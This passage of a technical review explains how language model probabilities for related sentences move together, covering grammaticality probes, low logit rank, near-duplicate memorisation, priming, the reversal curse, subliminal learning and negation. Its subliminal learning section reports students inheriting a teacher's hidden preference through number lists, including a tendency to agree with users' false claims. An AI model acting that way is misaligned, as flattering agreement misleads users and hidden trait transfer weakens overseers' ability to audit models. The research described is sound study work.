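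The reply shows that overlap doesn't prove a model has failed to learn grammar, but a model that had learned none would show overlap too. The evidence that the models learned grammar comes from the comparisons within pairs, where they still gave the faulty sentence the higher probability about a fifth of the time. Leivada and colleagues are also right that people can judge a single sentence in a way that a threshold on string probability cannot, since string probability measures grammaticality only indirectly, as it does truth.

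Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that language models rarely write faulty sentences if many of them are as probable as correct ones. Their own model suggests an explanation. All errors together have a probability of only about ε, so a sampled sentence is usually correct, even though some faulty sentences about common subjects are more probable than many correct sentences about rare ones.

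### Grammaticality inside the network

A network's internal vectors may separate what a sentence says from whether it contains errors better than its string probabilities do. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few tokens. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's vectors at the last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

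This classifier separated good from bad English sentences, as labelled by linguists, more accurately than string probability did, whether or not the sentences were paired. It also worked in other languages. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the classifier trained on English reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for string probability. String probability did better than the classifier on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, so the classifier was not just measuring string probability.

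Li and Kim checked this more directly in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters (*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, 2026). Their classifier used a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one condition, they computed this direction from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A classifier that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

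In comparisons within pairs, string probability was up to 13 points more accurate than the classifier in small models, but the classifier was up to 7 points more accurate in some larger models. Li and Kim also found that their direction mainly reflected grammaticality, but partly reflected other things that make a sentence acceptable. Neither study shows how much the network uses this information when it predicts the next token.

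### A table of contexts and continuations

Minimal pairs compare two sentences at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for regularities across thousands of contexts and continuations at once. Imagine a table with one row for each context, one column for each continuation, and a log-probability in each cell. A small part of it might look like this, with invented values:

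| | is open | is shut | is hot | is cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door | −2 | −3 | −8 | −7 |
| The soup | −9 | −9 | −2 | −3 |
| The oven | −5.5 | −6 | −5 | −5 |

The row for the oven is the average of the other two, so we could delete it and still reconstruct the whole table. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns from which we can build every row by scaling and adding, and this table has rank 2. If the value for "The oven is hot" were −4.8, the rank would be 3, but a table of rank 2 would still match it very closely.

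In a low-rank table, one short list of numbers describes each context and another describes each continuation. Each cell is the inner product of its context's list and its continuation's list. Any continuation, even a long one, therefore has similar log-probabilities after contexts with similar lists.

For single tokens, low rank follows from the network's design, because each logit is the inner product of a hidden embedding and an unembedding. If these vectors have 4,000 entries, the table of logits has rank at most 4,000, even with 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and billions of contexts. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, prevents the model from assigning an arbitrary set of next-token probabilities to each context independently.

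The limit does not extend to longer continuations, because the network computes a new hidden embedding after every token. Suppose the hidden embedding were a single number, so that the table for single tokens had rank 1. That number could still be any function of the context and the first part of the continuation. For instance, it could be 1 if the continuation so far exactly repeated the context, and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 different contexts as rows and the same 1,000 strings as columns, representing the first parts of continuations, these numbers would form a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No row is a combination of the others, so the table has rank 1,000. A low rank for longer continuations is therefore a property of the trained model that the architecture does not guarantee.

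### How low the rank is

Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 contexts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia. They joined each context to each continuation and recorded the model's logits for 50 likely next tokens. Any such table is a sum of patterns of rank 1, which one can sort from strongest to weakest. The strength of a pattern, known as its singular value, fell roughly according to a power law:

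strength of pattern *i* ≈ C / *i*^α

For OLMo-7B, α was about 0.536. If a table with 10,000 rows followed this law exactly, its 500 strongest patterns would account for about 76 percent of the sum of its squared entries. In a table of random numbers, the patterns would have similar strengths, so no small group of them would account for much of that sum.

When α is above 1/2, a fixed number of patterns is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the table becomes, but when α is below 1/2, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. The measured exponent is only just above 1/2. It stayed nearly the same in smaller parts of the table, but Golowich and colleagues note that it tends to fall slightly as tables grow. Their conclusion that the table of all possible contexts is also close to low rank is therefore an extrapolation with little margin.

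An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1B had an exponent of about 0.374. At that value, the 500 strongest patterns of a 10,000-row table would cover only about 42 percent. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in pretraining and then rose slowly towards its final level. Nobody knows why the structure appears so early. Its appearance coincides at least loosely with the stage when models rely on short-range statistics, which a few patterns could describe well, but nobody has tested whether the two are connected.

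The rows of the table also show which contexts the model treats as similar. For a passage about an airfield in Nigeria, the closest row among the 10,000 belonged to a passage about an air base in Canada. The closest match for a description of a German submarine was a description of a German floatplane. The contexts in each of these pairs are much more alike in subject than in wording. Other matches were less obvious, such as a passage on airline deregulation and one on a Green party.

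The relationships between rows persisted when Golowich and colleagues replaced the continuations with randomly shuffled tokens, and different trained models shared many of them. The researchers could also approximate the continuations of one prompt by combining the model's predictions after unrelated prompts. The resulting text was closer to the model's own predictions than text the same model generated from only the last five tokens. It still reflected the original prompt when the unrelated prompts were nonsense, though it read less naturally.

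Untrained and trained models shared slightly more of these relationships than expected by chance. Golowich and colleagues suggest that attention may be responsible, since even a model with random weights should make similar predictions after two contexts that differ in one token. This agrees with the proofs about averaging, but the overlap was small compared with that between trained models.

### Learning a model from its low rank

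A language model whose table has rank exactly *d* is equivalent to a much simpler machine that stores *d* numbers and computes the next token's logits as weighted sums of them. After each token, the machine multiplies the stored numbers by a matrix that depends on that token and its position. Real models have only approximately low rank, so the equivalence does not strictly apply to them.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proves that an algorithm can learn a close copy of any model of approximately low rank in a polynomial number of steps, if it can ask for the model's logits after any text it chooses. Ordinary samples of text would not be enough in general, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a parity problem with random errors, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn this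 from samples.

The theorem requires the approximation error to shrink in proportion to a large power of 1/*d* as the rank *d* increases. In OLMo2-1B, the measured error shrank only in proportion to about 1/*d*^0.1, so halving it requires roughly a thousand times the rank. The guarantee therefore does not yet cover real models. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a model of rank 4,000 from a small network trained on children's stories. The learned model's sentences were readable but odd, like one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

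### Accurate model or side effect of the network

The two sentences in a minimal pair would have correlated probabilities even under a perfect model of English text, so removing this correlation would make a model less accurate.

A model would be flawed if the probabilities it gave to similar sentences were more strongly correlated than their true probabilities in real text. Measuring this would require the true probability of each sentence, but most sentences are too rare to estimate this from any collection of text. Researchers could use an artificial language with known probabilities instead, but the results might not apply to English.

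Low rank also has two possible explanations. Text may contain a limited number of patterns, in which case any accurate model would have a table close to low rank. Or networks may be biased toward such tables even when the text is more varied. Golowich and colleagues found the structure in Mamba as well as in transformers, so it does not require attention. The untrained model lacked it, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce it. But all the trained models learned from human writing in much the same way, so either the writing or the training method could be the reason.

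A low rank at the end of training also does not imply that the cells of the table must change together during training. In the small table above, a training step could raise the value for "The oven is hot" and leave every other cell almost unchanged, and the rank would increase to 3. To find out which other cells change, researchers have to alter the training text in a known way, keep the network and the rest of the text the same, and compare the results.

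## Training experiments that plant a text and look for spillover

Researchers can test whether one text changes the probability of another by adding the first to a model's training data and comparing the result with a model trained without it. If everything else stays the same, any consistent difference must come from the planted text. In most of these experiments, researchers briefly continue training a small pretrained model. The results can establish that the planted text caused a change, but not how large the effect would be in the pretraining of a much bigger model, where any one text is a tiny part of the data.

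### Near-copies of a passage

Authors who suspect that companies train models on their books can hide many copies of a unique passage in the books, then check whether a model gives it an unusually high probability. But developers usually delete exact duplicates from their training data. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with some tokens replaced, would work instead.

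Researchers used Llama 2 to write 100 passages of 100 tokens each. For each passage, they made nine fuzzy duplicates by replacing R tokens at random positions with others that fit the context. They scattered each original and its duplicates through a separate public-domain book, then finetuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on all 100 books for one pass. To detect a planted passage, they divided the finetuned model's loss on the original by Llama 2's loss, which adjusts for some passages being easier to predict than others. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a planted passage has a lower ratio than a similar passage left out of the books.

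| What each book contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original ten times | 0.90 |
| The original and nine duplicates, R = 4 | 0.87 |
| The original and nine duplicates, R = 8 | 0.84 |
| The original and nine duplicates, R = 16 | 0.78 |
| The original and nine duplicates, R = 32 | 0.68 |
| The original once | 0.59 |

The chain rule alone explains little of this. A duplicate has the same factors as the original only up to its first replaced token, which comes after about 19 tokens on average with four replacements and about two with 32. Every later token follows a slightly different context. If the network treated each context separately, training on those later tokens would not affect the original's probability.

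Because the AUC also depends on the model and the learning rate, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye's *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026) expresses the effect of a fuzzy duplicate as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. They trained further models on between one and ten exact copies and found the number of copies, ν, that gave the same AUC as the original with its nine fuzzy duplicates. The relative effect of one fuzzy duplicate is then (ν − 1)/9. In one run with ten replaced tokens, ν was 6.36, so each fuzzy duplicate had about 0.60 of the effect of an exact copy.

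The averages over five runs for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, were:

| Tokens replaced out of 100 | Value of one duplicate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

Three other models with one to three billion parameters gave similar results, as did passages that were close to gibberish. The effect of near-copies evidently does not depend on the network understanding the passage. Replacing a single token can also change a sentence's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not", and nothing in these results suggests that such a copy would have a much weaker effect.

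Reordering tokens reduced a duplicate's value more than inserting random ones. When Shilov and colleagues inserted one random token after every 20, a duplicate kept 0.83 of its value. When they shuffled short runs of tokens so that a tenth of all token pairs changed relative order, it kept about 0.53.

Real training data contain many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. For passages that occurred 1,000 times, they estimated another 4,000 versions within 14 edits. Some came from templated text, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which repeat the same sentences but change the name and a few facts. In a model trained on such data, every commune's article helps raise the probability of the others.

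A study of naturally occurring text seems to contradict this. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) examined sequences that Pythia models had memorised, meaning a model given the first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. Among sequences with few exact duplicates and no simple repeating or counting pattern, those with more near-copies were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less likely. Many of the memorised ones were legal or religious texts, and the researchers conjecture that the models had learned the small differences between versions.

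The two results are compatible, because exact reproduction is a stricter test than a rise in probability. Suppose a legal clause exists in ten versions that differ only in a section number, and the model gives each number a probability of 0.1. Training on any version raises the probability of the wording they all share, but it also raises the probability of that version's number, which leaves less for the other nine. A model that always writes its most probable token can reproduce at most one of the ten versions.

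Shilov and colleagues also looked at what a model writes, but gave credit for partial matches. They gave a larger GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of a passage and scored its continuation from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the original. The average score was 0.34 after training on ten exact copies, 0.20 when nine of the ten copies each had ten tokens replaced, and 0.11 after training on the original alone. Prashanth and colleagues did not plant their texts, so sequences with many near-copies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

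### One surprising word

Training on a text can also affect how a model completes sentences that are not near-copies of it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, 2025) trained models on a made-up text about hurricanes that ended by claiming people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, a model also used "vermilion" to describe the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand.

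This was one of 1,320 texts, each built around one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword had 110 texts, which ranged from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly ordered words. Sun and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each text, adding it to 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training data. They then measured how much more probable the keyword had become after unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as one about the typical colour of sand. Their score, which they call priming, is the average over these prompts of

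P(keyword | prompt) after training / P(keyword | prompt) before training

A rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as a thousandfold increase, but the model would still rarely write the word. However, Sun and colleagues found that higher scores went with more frequent use of the keyword in generated text.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the planted text's keyword before training on it. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and the others caused very little. This held for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and for Meta's Llama. The pattern appeared after three exposures to the text, even when only one batch in 20 included it.

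The probabilities of rare words have more room to rise, which could produce such a pattern across different keywords. But Sun and colleagues also found it among the 110 texts for a single keyword. These texts were all tested with the same prompts, so the keyword started from the same probabilities and only the planted text varied.

The error signal for a single training step can't explain the threshold either. For the keyword it is −0.999 at a probability of one in a thousand and −0.99999 at one in 100,000. The first step pushes almost equally hard in both cases, but a less probable word needs more pushing. Suppose training continues until the keyword has a probability of 0.5 in its own text, and that 30 percent of the change in its log-odds carries over to a prompt about sand. The odds of the keyword after that prompt would then increase as follows:

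| Keyword's probability in the planted text before training | Increase in its odds after the other prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 times |
| 0.001 | 7.9 times |
| 0.00001 | 32 times |

In this invented case, more surprising words produce more priming, but the rise is steady, with no threshold. The case also predicts that priming should grow in step with how well the model learns the planted text. Sun and colleagues found this over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they don't yet know the mechanism.

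They had more success in reducing the effect. One method adds reworded versions of the planted text that lead up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas, making the word less improbable. On the 48 texts with the strongest effect, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. Plain rewordings and statements of the text's logical consequences helped less. This is good evidence that the word's low probability is a cause of the spillover, since the benefit doesn't come simply from having more text on the subject.

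The second method discards the largest 8 percent of the changes that training makes to the weights. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96 percent, while the model learned the planted text about as well and predicted Wikipedia text no worse. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident and cannot explain why it works. The result suggests that a model can learn a sentence with far less spillover than ordinary training causes, even though all sentences share the same weights.

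The spillover mostly stayed within a theme. "Vermilion" became much more probable after prompts about colours, but only slightly more probable after prompts about countries or jobs. We would expect this if training raises a word's probability wherever similar words fit, as in the network of Bengio and colleagues. But the planted text and the prompts about colours also share the word "color", so we cannot separate the effect of the theme from that of the shared word in this example.

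### The same fact in the opposite order

Training a model on one sentence does not always teach it to complete another with almost the same words and the same meaning. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail on "B is A". Their example is a model that learns that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany but cannot say who the ninth Chancellor was.

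Their main experiment used fictional celebrities, so the models could not have read about them before. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) says that GPT-4 invented the names and descriptions, and that the researchers paired them at random. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others. After finetuning, a model that had seen a celebrity in only one order gave the correct completion in the other order no more probability than a random alternative.

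Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. They report that it correctly answered 79 percent of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33 percent of questions such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. They did not control GPT-4's training text, which presumably mentions the famous child first far more often.

Autoregressive training makes this failure unsurprising. Training on the sentence about Scholz teaches the model to predict "ninth" and "Chancellor" after his name, but to predict "Olaf" only at the start of a sentence, before anything has mentioned the office. To answer the reversed question, the model must assign a high probability to "Olaf" after "The ninth Chancellor of Germany was", and it was never trained to make that prediction. This explanation is consistent with the influence-function measurements, in which reversing the order of two related phrases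 greatly reduced a text's influence.

The reversed sentence as a whole may still become more probable, because "Scholz" follows "Olaf" and "Chancellor" follows "ninth" in both versions. Swapping the two halves of a text reverses the order of about half its token pairs. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled blocks of ten tokens until about half the pairs were reversed, a duplicate was still worth 0.44 of an exact copy, compared with 0.31 when they scattered the blocks separately through the training data. So the log-probabilities of "A is B" and "B is A" may well rise together, while the probability of A given "B is" doesn't change. Whether we find a correlation therefore depends on whether we measure the probability of the whole sentence or only that of the answer.

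*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the usual shorthand for the reversal curse, failing to infer "B is A" from "A is B", is misleading. The failure affects any relation that has an inverse, such as parent and child, and swapping A and B does not always give a valid statement. "The whale is a mammal" does not imply "The mammal is a whale", so a model that raised the probability of both equally would be generalising too far.

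In later experiments, the reversal curse seems to come mostly from the order of the training text, not from a failure to learn inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a controlled study on artificial facts. When the training data contained facts in both orders, accuracy on the held-out questions was nearly the same in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) observes that the internet probably contains the most common facts in both orders, which may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long. It proposes training on reversed text to supply the missing order for other facts.

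The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80 percent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such objectives on four sets of reversal questions. Both worked only because hiding words forces the model to predict the name from the description as well as the description from the name. The models' internal vectors suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, both sentences become probable because training raises the probability of each one, not because the model has a single record of the fact.

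At least one result suggests that left-to-right models can learn the reverse of a fact from forward statements. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50 percent by changing only its finetuning data. They also proved that a single-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse with the same recipe. The curse remains easy to reproduce in controlled finetuning, but it is not a fixed limit of the architecture. GPT-4's scores from 2023 are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of 2026 fail in this way.

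### Numbers that carry a preference

Spillover can also link words that have neither meaning nor spelling in common. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's liking for an animal from lists of numbers, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
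2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They finetune a student, usually a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and count how often it mentions cats.

Zur and colleagues propose token entanglement as one explanation. Because of the softmax bottleneck, raising one token's logit tends to raise the logits of tokens with similar unembeddings, whatever the tokens mean.

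Suppose the unembeddings of "cat" and "482" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2. The instruction to love cats moves the teacher's hidden embedding 5 units in the direction of "cat". This adds 5 to the logit of "cat" and 1 to that of "482", so if the other logits stay the same, the odds of "482" rise about 2.7 times. The teacher's lists then contain "482" more often than they would without the instruction. As the student learns to write "482" more often, its hidden embedding moves towards "482", which by the same arithmetic raises the logit of "cat".

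The best evidence that unembeddings can carry a preference comes from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026). Madl trained students to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, but left the teacher's favoured token out of the loss. When that token was the name of a company or something similar, the student's probability for it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. The students also acquired a preference for a related class of names.

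Madl then tested whether the unembeddings were responsible by removing the part of the favoured token's unembedding that it shared with its closest neighbours. This almost eliminated the effect, whereas removing an equally large random part did not. The model still learned what the loss included and predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

Madl also trained students to match a teacher that agreed with users' false claims, leaving the words that mark agreement or correction out of the loss. The students acquired about 63 percent of the teacher's tendency to agree, but this time this tendency depended mainly on weights other than the unembeddings.

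Madl's students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for almost the whole vocabulary, whereas students in the original experiment were trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote. The case for token entanglement is weaker in experiments of the original kind. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested the proposed link without training, by telling a model that it loved a certain number and measuring the probability that it would name each of 18 animals as its favourite. The average correlation between this probability and the similarity of the unembeddings was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 in the 70B version.

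Llama stores a three-digit number as one token, but the two Qwen models that Velmurugan tested split it into digits, so no single unembedding represents the number. Velmurugan summed the digits' log-probabilities, as the chain rule requires, and found no positive association between a model's scores for numbers given an animal and its scores for the animal given a number. Averaging the log-probabilities instead produced an apparent association, but only because it mixed numbers of different lengths. Yet Cloud and colleagues had found subliminal learning in an earlier Qwen model. Velmurugan tested prompting, not training, so the test cannot rule out entanglement as a cause of that learning, but the simple account linking one number to one animal does not fit the Qwen results.

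Nief and colleagues instead trace the effect to the method of finetuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds to each large weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. Their width, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. The student picked up the teacher's preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and its preference for eagles most strongly at rank 64. Both effects weakened at higher and lower ranks, and the effect disappeared when finetuning could change all the weights. Nief and colleagues suggest that at certain ranks, the simplest way to reproduce the teacher's numbers also reproduces its preference.

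The effect also depended on the text before the question. In the original setup, both the training examples and the test questions began with the default instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 percent to as much as 50 percent with a matching instruction, but never exceeded 13 percent when the instruction was missing at test time. Switching off the LoRA changes at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

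This fits the fact that an autoregressive transformer computes the same vectors for a shared opening, whatever follows it. If finetuning on numbers changes those vectors, the change also affects the answer about animals. Training on one text can therefore affect how the model continues another that shares only its first sentence.

### Wording or meaning

The planted passages also tested whether similar wording or similar meaning does more to link probabilities. Shilov and colleagues usually made fuzzy duplicates by substituting words that fitted the context. When they used random words instead, which made a passage much less coherent, the value of a duplicate with ten replacements fell only from 0.65 to 0.54. Replacing five more tokens with fitting words reduced the value slightly more than switching to random words did. These measurements show that coherence matters much less than the number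 of shared tokens, although the 2024 version of their paper had called it important.

They then replaced the fuzzy duplicates with paraphrases written by three other models. The value of a paraphrase followed the amount of text it had in common with the original:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Four-token runs shared with the original | Value of one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 0.13 |
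| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 0.34 |

A passage with 15 random words in it had a larger effect (0.43) than any of these paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation is mostly syntactic, in that it depends on specific tokens rather than meaning.

Kazdan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in stronger models, where the gradients for a document and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated documents. For one small training step, the two studies should measure nearly the same thing. If the gradients for a passage and its paraphrase are equally long, training on the paraphrase reduces the loss on the passage by a fraction of what training on an exact copy would, and that fraction is about the cosine similarity of the two gradients.

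However, the studies compared this quantity with different standards. Kazdan and colleagues asked whether texts with the same meaning were closer to each other than unrelated texts were, while Shilov and colleagues asked how close such texts came to an exact copy. If a paraphrase has a gradient similarity of 0.2 and an unrelated text has one of 0.05, meaning clearly matters, but the paraphrase still has only a fifth of the effect of an exact copy.

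The length of the texts may matter even more. In Kazdan and colleagues' model, ρ is the share of the gradient that depends on meaning, after removing the part common to all documents. A paraphrase that fully preserves the meaning should be worth at least ρ, unless training on its wording makes the original less likely. The lowest value in the table therefore suggests that ρ was at most about 0.13 for 100-token passages in GPT-Neo.

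In a longer text, the effects of meaning can add up while the effects of particular words partly cancel. Suppose every token contributes the same small semantic part and an unrelated surface part. The squared length of the semantic total then grows with the square of the number of tokens n, but that of the surface total grows only with n. This gives

ρ = n*k* / (1 + n*k*)

where *k* is the ratio of the squared lengths for a single token. If ρ is 0.13 at 100 tokens, *k* is about 0.0015, and at 2,000 tokens, the length that Kazdan and colleagues used, ρ would be about 0.75. Real documents change subject and repeat their wording, so the true increase is probably smaller. But the same model could follow wording in a short passage and meaning in a long article.

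Length cannot explain why stronger models in the gradient study depended more on meaning, because all the models received the same documents. The planting experiments neither confirm nor contradict that trend. Shilov and colleagues found that fuzzy duplicates were worth slightly more in a model with 125 million parameters than in models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion, which could mean that very small models depend more on wording. But the two larger models gave similar results, and the comparison did not include paraphrases. The researchers also note that the balance may differ in larger models trained from scratch. Researchers could test both explanations by planting paraphrases and translations of short and long texts in both weak and strong models and measuring the gradients of the same pairs.

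## Statements and their negations

Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning. If a model's predictions depend on wording rather than meaning, it should complete a statement and its negation similarly. The tests that exposed this problem used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in blanks from the words on both sides, so it is not autoregressive. But in most of these tests the blank comes at the end of the sentence, so BERT has to rely on the words before it, as an autoregressive model would.

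### Filling in the blank after "not"

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) built 72 sentences, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree", from 18 nouns and nine categories used in a 1983 experiment on human readers. As the last word, "bird" should be more probable than "tree" after "A robin is a" and less probable after "A robin is not a". Two versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, gave the true word the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones. The larger version's top two completions of "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird".

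The human readers in the 1983 experiment had shown a similar pattern. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the brain produces an electrical response that reflects how expected the word was, and this response indicated that readers expected "bird" with or without the "not". But people can then work out that the negative sentence is false.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They started from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, and inserted a "not" or another negation into its templates, which gave them almost 43,000 negated sentences. These are some of the larger BERT's top completions, with their log-probabilities:

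| Sentence | Top completions |
|---|---|
| Birds can … | fly (−0.5), sing (−2.3), talk (−2.8) |
| Birds cannot … | fly (−0.3), sing (−3.6), speak (−4.1) |
| Lexus is owned by … | Toyota (−1.4), Renault (−2.0), Nissan (−2.4) |
| Lexus is not owned by … | Ferrari (−1.0), Fiat (−1.4), BMW (−3.7) |

"Fly" was even more probable after "cannot" than after "can". Across five models, the rankings of possible completions with and without the negation usually correlated above 0.85. Two sentences from the same template might have similar rankings anyway, so Kassner and Schütze also compared questions about different subjects, such as Einstein's and Newton's birthplaces. Rankings for different subjects were generally less correlated, so replacing the subject changed the predictions more than adding "not" did.

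However, negating a sentence often changed the larger BERT's top completion, which stayed the same for between 0.3 and 54 percent of the sentences, depending on the source of the facts. The change was sometimes sensible, as with Lexus, but a small shift in probabilities can also swap two close candidates for no good reason.

### Unnatural sentences and a reply

A language model can give the false word a higher probability and still model text correctly, because of the reporting bias in denials. "A robin is not a bird" is false but may well be more common than "A robin is not a tree", for instance in exercises that ask whether a statement is true.

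Ettinger found some support for this explanation in 16 additional items from another experiment. The larger BERT gave the true word the higher probability in all of the natural negative sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", but in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". Ettinger suspects that the natural kind appears more often in the training text.

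Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argue that the earlier tests confused two problems. "Birds cannot fly" makes sense if the speaker is looking at ostriches, so a model that completes "Birds cannot" with "fly" may understand negation but have no way of knowing the situation. Their own test supplies one:

"Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to …"

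A model that takes the first sentence into account should not answer "draw". To make the test hard, the verb was often chosen to be the one to which the same model gave the highest probability after "Jessica is a printer and she likes to". The results were compared with those for affirmative versions, in which Jessica tries to draw as often as possible and repeating the verb is fine.

The best model, a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) finetuned on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia, repeated the verb in about 8 percent of the negative cases and 52 percent of the affirmative ones. When the second sentence was about someone else, as in "Unlike him, Cleopatra does like to", it repeated the verb more than 85 percent of the time, so it had not just learned to avoid repetition.

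This shows that at least some models of that generation could carry a negation into the next sentence, though inconsistently. A finetuned BERT repeated its top prediction for the verb almost 40 percent of the time despite the negation. Placing an irrelevant sentence about the weather between the two others raised the finetuned RoBERTa's error rate to about 30 percent.

### Larger autoregressive models

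In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues tested autoregressive models, mainly GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. One task had 3,360 negated facts to complete, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", each with a list of wrong completions (here "painkiller", "drug", "medicine" and "NSAID"). They scored each model by its weighted hit rate, which is the total probability of the listed words among its top completions, divided by the total probability of all its top completions. If the top three are "drug" at 0.10, "food" at 0.06 and "toy" at 0.04, the weighted hit rate is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5.

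The actual rates were below 0.15 for every model, but they rose with size, and the smallest model did best. Truong and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to negation. The measure does not quite establish this, because it covers only the negated sentences. A model that has never learned what ibuprofen is will rarely predict "painkiller", with or without a "not". A larger model has learned more facts that it can wrongly produce in negated sentences, and Truong and colleagues themselves link the trend to better memory for the training text.

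A variation of the test gives clearer evidence. When the prompt first stated the fact, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of", the hit rate rose sharply. It rose further when a placeholder replaced the word "expectorant", so the models were probably copying a recent word rather than recalling a fact about expectorants. Kassner and Schütze had seen BERT copy recent words too, completing "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". Models could also copy the words that a denial repeats.

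The GPT-Neo models also did no better than guessing when asked whether two words were synonyms or antonyms, as we would expect if opposites have similar vectors. But Truong and colleagues cite a BERT model that reached 92.5 percent on this task after finetuning, so the vectors must contain some information that distinguishes opposites from synonyms.

### Three different failures

Different failures inside the model can produce the same wrong completion. The model may fail to represent the negation, so that its vectors are nearly the same with and without it. It may represent the negation but not use it when producing an answer. Or it may learn a claim during training from text that denies the claim, which could happen even if the model processes "not" correctly in a prompt.

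Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, report an apparent failure to represent negation. They compared the vectors BERT uses to summarise its input for pairs of contexts such as "there was a red car" and "there was no red car". Their cosine similarity was always between 0.986 and 1. After finetuning on a question-answering dataset, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.38 in the larger BERT, which then answered questions about the cars perfectly. The high initial similarity may partly reflect that pretrained BERT gives most inputs similar summary vectors. The vectors may also have differed slightly before finetuning, in a way that a suitable classifier could detect.

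### What six model families represent and what they answer

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used such classifiers to compare what a model represents with what it answers. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and the assistants their developers made from them by further training (post-training). The test set had 748 pairs of negated statements about geography, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For example, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true because Bokaro is in India.

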